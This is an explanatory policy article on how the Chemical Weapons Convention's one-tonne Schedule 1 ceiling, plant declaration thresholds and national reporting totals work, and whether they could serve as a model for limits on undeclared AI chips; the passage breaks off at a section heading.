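# National ceilings and plant thresholds in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and whether they suit undeclared AI chips

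## What does the Convention control, and why compare it with rules for AI chips?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. Governments began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force on 29 April 1997. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* puts the membership at 193 states, which the treaty calls States Parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, receives members' reports and sends inspectors.

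Chemicals that can kill people also go into plastics, dyes and medicines, so the Convention's negotiators outlawed a purpose rather than the substances themselves. They also set quantities to help inspectors check that states respect the ban. One limits each state to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals, and others set the amount above which a plant that handles less dangerous ones must report itself. An international agreement on AI would face a similar difficulty with AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI systems, because the same hardware can serve an ordinary business or a forbidden project. This raises the question of whether such an agreement could borrow the Convention's two levels, with a national limit on undeclared chips and a threshold for each site.

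### A ban on purposes, with lists attached

Under Article II of the treaty, as printed in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The same rule, called the general-purpose criterion, applies to precursors, which are substances that react to form toxic chemicals. The permitted purposes cover industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical intended for weapons purposes is a chemical weapon whether or not the treaty lists it.

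Under this definition, a large quantity can therefore count against the holder, but a small quantity is never a defence. A laboratory that keeps several hundred kilograms of the nerve agent sarin to test gas masks has far more than the tests require. One gram of sarin meant for an attack is still a chemical weapon, and none of the tonnages elsewhere in the treaty makes it lawful.

Chlorine, the standard example, is on none of the Convention's lists, and industry uses it all over the world. Yet according to The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?*, written during the investigation of an attack on the Syrian town of Douma, chlorine is a chemical weapon whenever someone releases it to harm people. The drafters chose broad wording to cover unknown and future toxic chemicals as well as familiar ones, according to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. A closed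 list would always have missed new chemicals until members added them. When members added four entries to the list of most dangerous chemicals in 2020, the general-purpose criterion already covered those substances if anyone intended them as weapons.

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by the danger they pose and by how much legitimate industry needs them. Inspectors use these lists to determine where to look.

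Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and that either have a history as weapons or are closely related to chemicals that do. It includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and HN2, a nitrogen mustard that blisters skin but whose salts are used as medicines. The UK government's *CWC Schedule 1 Licensing Regime* (2025) exempts authorised pharmaceutical products containing these salts from the licence that British law otherwise requires, provided that the quantity held matches the medical use.

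Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. One is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. The OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals* (2014) lists its uses in inks, dyes, textiles, cosmetics and arthritis drugs. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may produce in bulk. It includes phosgene, a lung-damaging gas that armies used in the First World War. Manufacturers now need it to make polyurethane, polycarbonate resins, insecticides and some medicines.

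The Convention controls chemicals less strictly the more commercially important they are. It caps how much of the Schedule 1 chemicals a state may have. It does not cap thiodiglycol or phosgene, and relies on reports and inspections to show that nobody is turning them into weapons.

### Who reports and who checks

A declaration is a formal report from a state to the OPCW. Within 30 days of joining, each state must say whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, give their precise location, total quantity and a detailed inventory. It must also declare the relevant activities of its civilian industry, first when it joins and then every year. Companies normally report to a National Authority, an office that every member must designate, and the government compiles the results and forwards them to the OPCW. In Britain that office sits in the energy ministry and can prosecute firms that break the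 rules.

The OPCW has three bodies. All the member states meet in the Conference of the States Parties, normally once a year, and elect 41 members to an Executive Council that oversees compliance. The Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors and checks that members comply.

Most of that checking happens in routine inspections, in which inspectors visit a site that a government has declared and compare what they see with the declaration. At a Schedule 2 plant, they look at records, take samples, and try to confirm that production matches the reported figures, that nobody has diverted the chemical, and that the plant is not making anything from Schedule 1. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* describes these visits as cooperative rather than investigative. This approach makes the visits tolerable to industry but also limits them, since a visit to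 a declared factory reveals little about an undeclared one elsewhere.

The Convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions of that kind. Any member may request one at any location in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state may not refuse. It may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of all its members vote, within 12 hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in that decision.

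The inspected state also has protections. The requesting state must supply the information behind its concern, and the inspected state may shield sensitive equipment and data unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also propose an alternative to full access if it makes every reasonable effort to settle the facts. A routine inspection checks whether a declaration is accurate, while a challenge inspection can check whether something is missing from it.

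### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which make up most of the work of training an AI model. Running a finished model for users, called inference, requires the same ability, and most chips used for one can do the other. Operators usually install thousands of these chips together in datacenters, connected by fast links. Ordinary computers contain processors too, so an agreement would need a cutoff for which processors it covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that campaigns for an international halt to developing more powerful AI, considers most chips outside datacenters too weak to need monitoring for now. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart adds that states would have to move the cutoff as algorithms improve.

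Chemicals can be measured by weight, and computing can be measured in FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. A total in FLOP measures how much calculation somebody has done, and FLOP per second measures speed. An H100-equivalent is a unit of capacity equal to the computing power of one H100, a datacenter chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The H100 can perform at best about 10^15 operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and a newer chip with three times that speed counts as three H100-equivalents. Without such a conversion, a limit of 10,000 chips would allow more computing power with every generation of hardware.

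The two units connect through a simple product:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds of use × share of the peak achieved

If 1,000 H100s run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of their peak, they perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Half as many chips, working equally efficiently, would need 200 days to do the same. A limit on chips therefore restrains how fast someone can train a model, and only indirectly how large the training run can eventually become.

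There are three reasons for an AI treaty to track where chips are. First, the most capable models have tended to come out of the largest training runs, so the amount of computing is a usable, if imperfect, proxy for what a model can do. Second, computing needs physical hardware, which inspectors can count, check for tampering and watch with cameras. Third, a government that promises to run no large training projects cannot prove it unless others know which buildings to examine. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than datacenters, arguing that many datacenters never train AI and that the chip supply chain has bottlenecks where control is easier.

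### A count with gaps in it

No such count will be complete. Chips break, change hands and sit in storage, and some owners will lie. Engineers can build chips that confirm their rough location by timing signals to several servers, but MIRI concedes that a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key from a present-day chip and fake its location. Chemical weapons declarations can be incomplete too. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs discovered in Syria, from a stock that the Assad government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

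A threshold for each site also allows a government to hold many chips undeclared by spreading them over small sites. Suppose an agreement required every site with 100 or more H100-equivalents to be declared, and a government secretly placed 64 in each of 500 buildings. Every building would be below the threshold, but together they would hold 32,000 H100-equivalents, enough on the assumptions above for about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. MIRI expects this response, because close monitoring of large datacenters gives a cheater a reason to spread a training run over many small ones.

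The sum overstates what the government would gain. Chips that train one model together must exchange data constantly, and links between buildings are much slower than links inside one, so the 500 sites would probably fall well short of the 40 per cent assumed here. The size of the shortfall depends partly on methods for distributed training, which keep improving. But a rule that limits only single sites does not limit the national total, which is the reason to consider adding a national ceiling.

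### Ceiling, reporting trigger and tolerance

What sort of number, though? Discussions of thresholds easily run together a ceiling, a reporting trigger and a tolerance.

A ceiling limits what a state may lawfully have, and a state that exceeds it breaks the rules even if it reports everything it has. A reporting trigger doesn't limit the amount, but crossing it obliges somebody to file a declaration and perhaps to receive inspectors. The Convention uses the figure of one tonne for both. A state with 1.1 tonnes of Schedule 1 chemicals has violated the treaty, while a dye works that consumes 1.1 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year only has to file a declaration, and could lawfully consume 50 tonnes.

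A tolerance is the largest discrepancy inspectors will accept before they call it a breach or demand a response. Suppose that, according to sales records, a country has 100,000 AI chips, but inspectors can find only 98,500. The missing 1,500 may be scrap, clerical error or the start of a secret datacenter. The tolerance can be generous where the ceiling is strict, or the reverse, because the tolerance depends on how well people can measure and the ceiling on how much they are willing to permit.

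The Convention sets a ceiling for Schedule 1 chemicals and reporting thresholds for plants, but it sets no tolerance. The duty to declare chemical weapons has no minimum quantity, so a single hidden shell is a violation. The rules for civilian chemicals do not specify an amount that may go missing either. Instead, if the Secretariat finds doubts or ambiguities that it cannot resolve with the government concerned, it must inform the Executive Council, which uses its judgement to decide what to do.

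The phrase "a national limit on undeclared chips" can mean two things. It could be a ceiling on the chips a country may lawfully keep at sites too small to declare, for which the Convention's one-tonne rule is a precedent. Or it could be a tolerance, meaning the number of chips that may be missing from the records before other governments react, and the Convention sets no such number for chemicals.

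## What does the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals restrict?

The one-tonne ceiling comes from the Verification Annex, a technical supplement that takes up more than half of the Convention's text. Part VI of the annex covers Schedule 1 chemicals, and its second paragraph sets four conditions for any state that wants to produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use them. According to the text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state must meet all four together:

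- It applies the chemicals only to research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- It keeps to types and quantities that those purposes can justify.
- It never has more than 1 tonne in total for those purposes.
- In any year it acquires no more than 1 tonne in total for those purposes, counting production, withdrawals from chemical weapons stocks and transfers.

These purposes are narrower than those Article II allows for toxic chemicals in general. They exclude industry, farming and law enforcement, so a police force may lawfully keep tear gas but no sarin. The U.S. government interprets "protective purposes" as work that determines whether defensive equipment and measures are adequate.

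The condition that quantities be justified sets no numerical limit, but for many states it probably restricts stocks long before they reach one tonne. A laboratory that kept several hundred kilograms of sarin to test gas masks would break this condition even though its stock was below the ceiling. No justification can raise the one-tonne ceiling, and a government is not entitled to hold that much without one.

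The ceiling applies to all Schedule 1 chemicals added together. A state with 500 kg of mustard gas, 300 kg of sarin and 250 kg of VX has 1,050 kg and is in breach, although none of the three reaches a tonne. Only weight counts, so a kilogram of VX adds as much to the total as a kilogram of mustard gas, which is far less lethal. Under OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a guide for the officials who fill in the declaration forms, governments report only the weight of the chemical in a product, so 10 kg of a 5 per cent solution adds 500 g.

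The ceiling covers only what a state keeps for permitted purposes, so it excludes weapons awaiting destruction. Otherwise the states with large stockpiles would have been in breach on the day they joined. A state could move some of this material into its laboratories, where it counted towards the ceiling. All states together have withdrawn 2.913 tonnes in this way since 1997, out of about 70,494 tonnes of declared weapons in the most dangerous category (OPCW, 2025).

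### A limit on stock and a limit on flow

Two of the four conditions use the same figure but restrict different things: the amount on the shelf at any moment, and the amount that arrives over a year. At any date, the most that a state may still acquire is the smaller of these two remainders:

1,000 kg − amount held now

1,000 kg − amount already acquired this year

Suppose a state starts the year with no Schedule 1 chemicals, acquires 700 kg by June and uses 600 kg in tests. It then holds 100 kg, so the stock limit would let it acquire another 900 kg, but the yearly limit allows only 300 kg more. A state that carries over 800 kg from December has its full yearly allowance on 1 January, but the stock limit lets it add only 200 kg until it uses some of what it holds.

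With a stock limit alone, a state could make and use up 900 kg every month, or more than 10 tonnes a year, without ever holding a tonne. It would also have a plant and a trained workforce that could later make weapons. If there were only a yearly limit, the state could put a tonne aside each year and have 10 tonnes after a decade.

The yearly and stock limits together still leave a gap in timing. States report by calendar year, and if the yearly limit also follows the calendar year, a state could acquire a tonne in December, use it up and acquire another in January. The stock limit only prevents it from holding both tonnes at once.

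The yearly limit counts everything a state acquires, without subtracting what it passes on. A state that makes 600 kg and sends 500 kg to an ally may still acquire only 400 kg more that year, and the ally must count the 500 kg against its own limit. The ally may not pass the chemicals on to a third country, and neither state may trade in them with a state outside the Convention.

Acquisition also covers extraction from nature, which matters for the two toxins on Schedule 1. Ricin comes from castor beans, and some algae produce saxitoxin. Castor oil mills process beans that contain ricin, but they don't have to report it because their process destroys the ricin without isolating it.

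The limit is harder to apply to a chemical that exists only in the middle of a manufacturing process. In a 2005 decision reprinted in the OPCW's handbook, the member states agreed to declare such an intermediate as production if it is stable enough to isolate, even if nobody isolates it. The intermediate would barely add to a country's stock, but every kilogram could count toward the yearly limit. The OPCW's scientific advisers knew of no process that worked this way with a Schedule 1 chemical. The members still foresaw that the production limits might one day obstruct legitimate work, so they instructed the Executive Council to act on any request for an amendment within two regular sessions.

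### Where a state may produce the chemicals

Part VI also restricts where production may happen. The default site is the single small-scale facility, but the annex allows three other kinds of site, each limited to smaller amounts.

| Place of production | Permitted purposes | Limit | Declaration and routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility, one per state | All four | The national limits of 1 tonne; reaction vessels of up to 100 litres, and up to 500 litres in total for vessels above 5 litres | Yes |
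| One other facility for protective purposes | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Laboratories, any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

Five 100-litre vessels use up the volume limit at the single small-scale facility, though glassware of 5 litres or less doesn't count towards it. The production lines must also run in batches, not continuously. The U.S. government says these rules are meant to make significant forbidden production at the site difficult in practice.

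The limit on vessel volume does not by itself keep yearly output within a tonne. If one run of all the equipment yielded 50 kg, the twenty-first run of the year would break the yearly limit. The volume rule is useful mainly because it is easy to check. An inspector can measure a vessel in one visit, but must go through a year's records to check a year's production.

Protective work faces the tightest rules, presumably because it is the closest to weapons work. A state may make Schedule 1 chemicals for it at no more than two places, and according to the OPCW both must declare any amount they make. A defence laboratory that makes one gram of sarin to test a detector must therefore declare it and can be inspected, although a university can make 90 g of a nitrogen mustard for medical research without either requirement.

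Under the treaty, facilities that make more than 100 g must declare and laboratories that make less need not, so neither rule covers exactly 100 g. The OPCW's handbook resolves this by requiring government approval from 100 g upwards. A country can have any number of 10 kg facilities for research and medicine, but they share the national one-tonne ceiling, so a hundred of them at full output would use all of it.

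### What inspectors can check

At least 180 days before a new single small-scale facility opens, the government must send the OPCW its exact location, detailed diagrams and an inventory of its equipment. It must also conclude an agreement with the OPCW on how inspections will work. After each year, the government reports how much of each Schedule 1 chemical the facility made, by what method and from which precursors. The report also covers what the facility used and for what purpose, what it received and shipped, the largest amount it stored at any time and the amount left at the end of the year. At least 90 days before each year begins, the government must separately declare the facility's expected production.

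Inspectors compare these figures with what they find on site, with help from monitoring instruments. Under paragraph 21, they aim to verify that the state has correctly declared the quantities produced and, "in particular, that their aggregate amount does not exceed 1 tonne". Production figures alone could not show whether the total is within this limit, so the U.S. government concludes that inspectors must also verify how much the facility acquired, consumed and stored.

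At facilities with a 10 kg limit, inspectors check that the site makes only the Schedule 1 chemicals it has declared, that the quantities are correct and fit the stated purpose, and that nobody diverts the product to another use. They do not check compliance with the one-tonne limit.

Inspectors sometimes find a chemical that was missing from the forecast and record it as an "undeclared Schedule 1 chemical". These cases are usually less serious than they sound. The OPCW attributes them to the difficulty of predicting a laboratory's needs a year ahead, and asks the government to amend its forecast or include the chemical in its next annual report.

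A visit to one facility cannot show that a whole country is below the ceiling. Someone must add up the figures from every site, and the OPCW's Schedule 1 forms cover individual facilities and transfers, with no form for a national total. The Secretariat can do much of this addition. Production is straightforward to add up, but stocks are harder because each facility reports its own peak. Suppose one site peaked at 700 kg in March, then shipped 400 kg to a second site, which peaked at 400 kg in October. The peaks add up to 1,100 kg, although the state never had more than 700 kg.

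Stock held by facilities that don't produce Schedule 1 chemicals is harder still to track. The member states noted in their 2005 decision that consumption by itself is not a declarable activity, and the reporting duties in Part VI apply to facilities that produce. If the single small-scale facility sends 5 kg to a test range that produces nothing, the facility reports the shipment, its recipient and its purpose. The test range does not report how much it has left in December, although the remainder still counts towards the country's one-tonne limit.

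Governments also round the quantities they declare at facilities to three significant figures, so 1,004 kg becomes 1,000 kg in the declaration. The legal limit allows no rounding, so a state with 1,004 kg is in breach even if its declaration looks compliant.

These difficulties matter less because few facilities exist. At the end of 2024, according to the OPCW, 24 member states had 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities between them, so at least 20 of those states had only one. Inspectors visited 11 facilities that year and spent about 21 inspector-days on each visit, compared with about 8 at the ordinary chemical factories that make up most of the inspection programme.

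The number of states has held steady since then. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 24 states that forecast Schedule 1 activities for 2026, including three that submitted their forecasts after the deadline. The list includes China, India, Iran, Pakistan and the United States, but not Russia. It covers only facilities that governments have declared.

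### A tonne that nobody reports

Laboratories that make less than 100 g a year are exempt from declarations and routine inspections, but their output still counts towards the national one-tonne limit. If 10,000 laboratories in one country each made 99.9 g in a year, they would make 999 kg in total. The country would be almost at its yearly limit, and none of that production would have been reported to the OPCW.

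A country that also produces at declared facilities would need far fewer laboratories to exceed the limit. If it had declared 950 kg, 501 laboratories making 99.9 g each would take it over one tonne. Stockpiling would also reduce the number of laboratories needed, because the 100 g limit applies to what a laboratory makes in a year, not what it keeps. If 1,000 laboratories each made 99.9 g a year and kept all of it, they would hold 999 kg after ten years.

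The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to imagine a country with ten thousand laboratories of this kind. That would be more than 350 times the number of declared Schedule 1 facilities in the world. Each laboratory would need a research, medical or pharmaceutical purpose that justified its quantity, and some of this work involves tiny amounts. For example, the member states relaxed the notice period for medical and diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, which is one twenty-thousandth of 100 g.

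The scheme would be just as awkward for a government that wanted to cheat. It would have to tell thousands of chemists about the plan, when one hidden workshop could do the same job. It would also gain no legal protection, since the Convention forbids any quantity of a chemical meant for a weapon. The U.S. government considers routine verification unfeasible at such small levels, but notes that other states can still request a challenge inspection if they suspect a laboratory.

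The law therefore does leave a gap, but it makes little practical difference, at least to the national total. Even 99 g of nerve agent in a single laboratory could be very dangerous if misused, but a national ceiling doesn't prevent that, so governments have to rely on licences and criminal law.

The exemption is tolerable because few places can make these chemicals and each is allowed to make very little. Nothing in Part VI limits the number of exempt laboratories. A similar exemption for AI chips would be riskier, since many ordinary businesses could each have a few.

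### The other one-tonne figures

The one-tonne figure appears twice more in Article II, in the definition of a chemical weapons production facility. The treaty applies this term to equipment and buildings designed, built or used since 1946 to make chemical weapons or fill munitions with them. States must declare these facilities and then destroy them or, with permission, convert them to peaceful use. Fourteen states declared 97 facilities, then destroyed 74 and converted 23.

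The one-tonne figure first appears in the Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility, where it is a threshold for civilian demand. Equipment meets the definition if the last stage of production involves a Schedule 1 chemical, or any other chemical that could serve as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country concerned. A plant for a new, unlisted poison with no customers would therefore meet the definition, but a plant for phosgene in a country with a large plastics industry would not.

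In the second, the tonne measures what a plant could make. A facility that could produce less than 1 tonne of these chemicals a year is not a production facility under the treaty. Capacity means the yearly output that test runs have demonstrated under the best conditions or, if there is no such figure, the output that the design should allow. Actual production doesn't matter, so a plant with a capacity of 5 tonnes meets the definition even if it has made only 20 kg. Running at full speed for years would not bring a workshop with a capacity of 800 kg within the definition.

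Under the exemption, the owner of such a workshop does not have to destroy or convert it as a production facility. Making weapons there is still forbidden, and anyone who makes Schedule 1 chemicals there for a permitted purpose must stay within the limits of Part VI. Ten workshops with a capacity of 800 kg each could all fall outside the definition, though together they could make 8 tonnes. The state could lawfully use only one of them as its single small-scale facility, and only if its equipment met the limits on vessels.

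The single small-scale facility has its own exemption because its vessels might be able to produce a tonne or more a year if run often enough. Without the exemption, that capacity would require the state to destroy or convert the one place where Part VI allows it to make these chemicals in quantity.

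## Which plants must declare, and who counts the amounts below the threshold?

Unlike the one-tonne ceiling, the Schedule 2 and 3 thresholds in Parts VII and VIII of the Verification Annex determine only which sites must report their work and which may receive inspectors. For sites below those thresholds, the Convention relies on each government to add up activity across the whole country and send the OPCW a national total.

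The national total is the closest the Convention comes to counting what lies below a site threshold. Negotiators of an AI agreement that left small groups of chips undeclared might want to copy it, but the Convention's members apply it quite differently from one another.

### Thresholds for plants

Schedule 2 has three entries for toxic chemicals in Part A and a longer list of precursors in Part B. The toxic chemicals are BZ, a drug that armies developed to incapacitate soldiers; PFIB, a poisonous gas that forms as a by-product in making fluorinated plastics; and Amiton, a former insecticide related to VX. The treaty marks BZ with an asterisk and gives it the lowest threshold. The Schedule 2 figures below come from Part VII, as printed in *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, and the Schedule 3 figures come from Part VIII, in *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals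 and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals*, both on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Chemicals | Activity that counts | Declaration above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ | Production, processing or consumption | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| PFIB and the Amiton family | Production, processing or consumption | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, Part B | Production, processing or consumption | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
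| Schedule 3 | Production | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Each declaration threshold applies to one chemical, and a plant must exceed it, so exactly 1 tonne of thiodiglycol requires no declaration.

Part IX adds a rule for organic chemicals that are on none of the schedules. According to the OPCW, a site must declare if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year in total, or if it has a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a single chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine. Sites that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

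All these thresholds measure activity during a year, and storage does not count as activity. Production means forming a chemical by reaction, processing means treating it physically (by purifying or diluting it, for instance), and consumption means converting it into another chemical. A trader could keep 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a warehouse without having a declarable plant, because the OPCW's handbook excludes sites that only import or export, and members agreed in 1997 that packaging does not count as processing.

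The Schedule 3 rule covers even less, since it counts only production. A factory that buys 5,000 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and turns all of it into other products has nothing to declare under Part VIII.

When a state joins the convention, it must declare every site that has made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical for weapons since 1 January 1946, no matter how small the amount.

Schedule 2 declarations are also more detailed than Schedule 3 declarations. They give the amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, as well as each plant's production capacity and the purpose of the work. A Schedule 3 site reports its production only as a range, such as 30 to 200 tonnes or 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes.

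### Does a site add its plants together?

A plant is a largely self-contained building or area with one or more production units. A plant site is a group of plants in one place under one operator, and includes shared offices, laboratories and warehouses. Companies and officials often confuse plants with production units. The OPCW advises that a building with several sets of equipment generally counts as one plant.

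Whether a site must declare can depend on this distinction. If one building has two production lines that each make 600 kg of thiodiglycol, it is a single plant making 1.2 tonnes, which is above the threshold. If the lines are in separate buildings, they may count as two plants making 600 kg each, and the site must declare only if it has to add the two amounts together.

Part VII requires declarations from sites that "comprise one or more plant(s) which produced, processed or consumed" more than the threshold. This wording could mean that one plant must exceed the threshold alone or that several may exceed it together. The rest of the text supports counting each plant separately. Paragraph 7 requires details of "each plant" that falls under the threshold rule, which suggests that plants meet or fail it individually. Where the drafters wanted a total, they wrote "aggregate", as in the 200-tonne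 inspection threshold for Schedule 3. Part IX also uses "one or more plants" in its rule for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine chemicals, and the OPCW interprets this in its handbook as a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes by itself.

The United States counts each plant separately. Under *Activities Involving Schedule 2 Chemicals*, regulations from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a site must declare only if at least one of its plants exceeds the threshold, and it leaves plants that don't out of its figures. Amounts from different activities are not added together either, so a plant that produced 800 kg of thiodiglycol and consumed 300 kg in the same year would have nothing to declare. BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 3 Chemicals* applies the same approach to the 30-tonne threshold.

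Britain adds up the output of all the plants on a site. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 2 chemicals* (2025) gives the example of three plants on one site that make 50, 30 and 45 kg of a Part A chemical with a 100 kg threshold. Together they make 125 kg, so the site must declare all three. If they made 20, 25 and 15 kg, the total would be 60 kg and the site would not have to declare them. For Schedule 3, the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 chemicals* (2025) requires a declaration from a site whose three plants expect to make 20, 5 and 15 tonnes, a total of 40 tonnes. An American site with the same figures would declare nothing, because the United States counts each plant separately and no plant in these examples exceeds the threshold alone.

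The treaty text therefore supports counting each plant separately, while Britain has companies add together the amounts of the same chemical made by all plants on a site. Suppose a site has eight plants that each make 29 tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical, for a total of 232 tonnes. In Britain, the site would have to declare this production and would be above the inspection threshold. In the United States, which counts each plant separately, it would not have to declare the production, and inspectors would have no routine right to visit because of it. Neither country adds separate sites together, even if one company owns them all.

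### Which years and mixtures count

A Schedule 2 site must declare if it exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years or expects to exceed it in the next one. For example, a dye works that consumes 1.5 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2023 and none afterwards must file for 2023, 2024 and 2025, reporting zero for the last two years, and can then stop. The inspection threshold covers the same years, so inspectors can visit an occasionally used plant even when it is idle.

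For Schedule 3, only production in the previous and the next year counts. A plant that makes 100 tonnes once every four years would not have to be declared in between.

Governments must report each year's figures within 90 days after the year ends. They must send forecasts at least 60 days before a year begins and report any additional planned work at least five days before it starts. According to the OPCW, many of these later reports arrive late, and the Secretariat often learns of the additional work only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection.

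When a site falls below the threshold, several governments stop mentioning it in their declarations, so the Secretariat cannot tell whether production fell or the government forgot to declare the site. The OPCW recommends that governments at least list such sites as below the threshold.

The treaty also exempts most weak mixtures. Plants must declare these mixtures only where the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it pose a risk. The treaty gives no percentages, so members had to agree on them later. In 2000 they exempted mixtures with 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 2 Part B or Schedule 3 chemical.

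States did not agree on a rule for mixtures containing Part A chemicals until 2009. Mixtures with 1 per cent or less of these chemicals are exempt. Those with between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt only if the yearly amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 10 kg for BZ and 1 tonne for the others.

The Part A rule depends on both concentration and weight, as intended under the treaty. The 30 per cent rule depends only on concentration, so a site could make 1,000 tonnes of a 30 per cent mixture, containing 300 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, without declaring it. In Britain, at least, a company cannot avoid declaring by diluting its product at the last step, because the limit applies to the concentration at any point in the operation.

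American rules exempt more mixtures than the members' decision does. In April 2026 BIS still counted Part A chemicals only in mixtures containing at least 10 per cent, and Schedule 3 chemicals only in mixtures containing at least 80 per cent. A plant that processed 2 tonnes of PFIB in an 8 per cent mixture would have to declare under the members' decision, but not under the American rules.

### How many inspections can follow

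Schedule 2 sites above the inspection threshold receive an initial inspection, and the risk they pose determines how often inspectors return. Inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice and may stay up to 96 hours. The Secretariat picks Schedule 3 sites at random, weighted by geography and what it knows about each site. It gives at least 120 hours' notice, the visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if the government agrees. No site of either kind receives more than two routine inspections a year under these rules.

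In 2024 the OPCW inspected 42 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 137 of the other organic chemical sites. The treaty puts a yearly cap on how many inspections a country can receive at the last two kinds combined:

maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of the country's declared Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, or 20 if that is lower

A country with 100 such sites can receive 3 + 5 = 8 inspections a year. The maximum of 20 applies to countries with 340 sites or more, since 5 per cent of 340 is 17. A country with 2,000 sites can therefore receive only 20 a year, and inspectors would need a century to visit each site once. An average site's yearly chance of a visit is at most 8 per cent in the country with 100 sites and 1 per cent in the country with 2,000.

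The number of inspections in Britain has come close to the cap. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), one organisation declared Schedule 3 production in 2024 and 69 declared other organic chemicals. If each had one site, the cap was 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, and Britain received six of these inspections. In 2015, 2016 and 2019 it received seven, again the largest whole number below the cap on the same assumption.

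### What the national total adds

Parts VII and VIII both begin by requiring governments to report aggregate national data. For each Schedule 2 chemical, a government reports how much the country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous year. For each Schedule 3 chemical, it reports only production, imports and exports. It breaks trade down by partner country but doesn't name companies or list shipments.

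The treaty sets no minimum for these totals. Read literally, it would require a government to report a few grams that a university made for research. In October 2002 the Conference of the States Parties adopted guidelines (C-7/DEC.14) that applied the plant thresholds to most national totals. According to the OPCW, a government reports a Schedule 2 activity if the country's total exceeds 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. It reports imports or exports of a Schedule 3 chemical if they exceed 30 tonnes.

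Suppose forty separate sites in one country each make 0.9 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. None exceeds 1 tonne, so none has to declare a plant, whether the country follows the British or the American method. The government must still report the national production of 40 × 0.9 = 36 tonnes. The national total has no ceiling, so making this much breaks no rule.

The OPCW would learn the amount but not where the plants are. If declared plants in the same country had made another 100 tonnes, the national figure would be 136 tonnes, and the Secretariat could infer that 36 tonnes came from undeclared plants. Inspectors could not visit these plants routinely, but another state could still request a challenge inspection.

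The subtraction works less well for Schedule 3, because sites report only ranges. If a government reports national production of 1,500 tonnes and its only declared site reports between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes, the undeclared plants could have made anything from nothing to 500 tonnes.

A country can also build up a stock without reporting anything, because each activity has to exceed the threshold by itself. If it produces 0.9 tonnes of a Part B chemical in a year, imports another 0.9 tonnes and consumes 0.9 tonnes, no total reaches 1 tonne, but its stock grows by 0.9 tonnes. After ten such years it would hold 9 tonnes.

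The guidelines do not cover national production of Schedule 3 chemicals, and by the 2022 revision of the OPCW's handbook members had still not agreed on any that do. The treaty requires each government to declare how much its country produced, but there is no agreed rule on whether it must survey plants below 30 tonnes. If a country had forty plants that each made 29 tonnes, its government might report the full 1,160 tonnes, or it might add up only its declared plants and report zero.

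The 2002 decision also lets each government choose how it collects the data. At the end of 2024, only Tonga had yet to submit its initial industry declaration, according to OPCW (2025). But a government that has never asked its small users for figures cannot include their amounts in a total.

The national total is therefore more useful for detecting evasion by companies than by governments. If a firm split its production among small sites to avoid declaring it, the total would still include the amount, provided that officials collected figures from every producer. A government that organised such a scheme itself could leave the amount out.

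### Two ways to count small users
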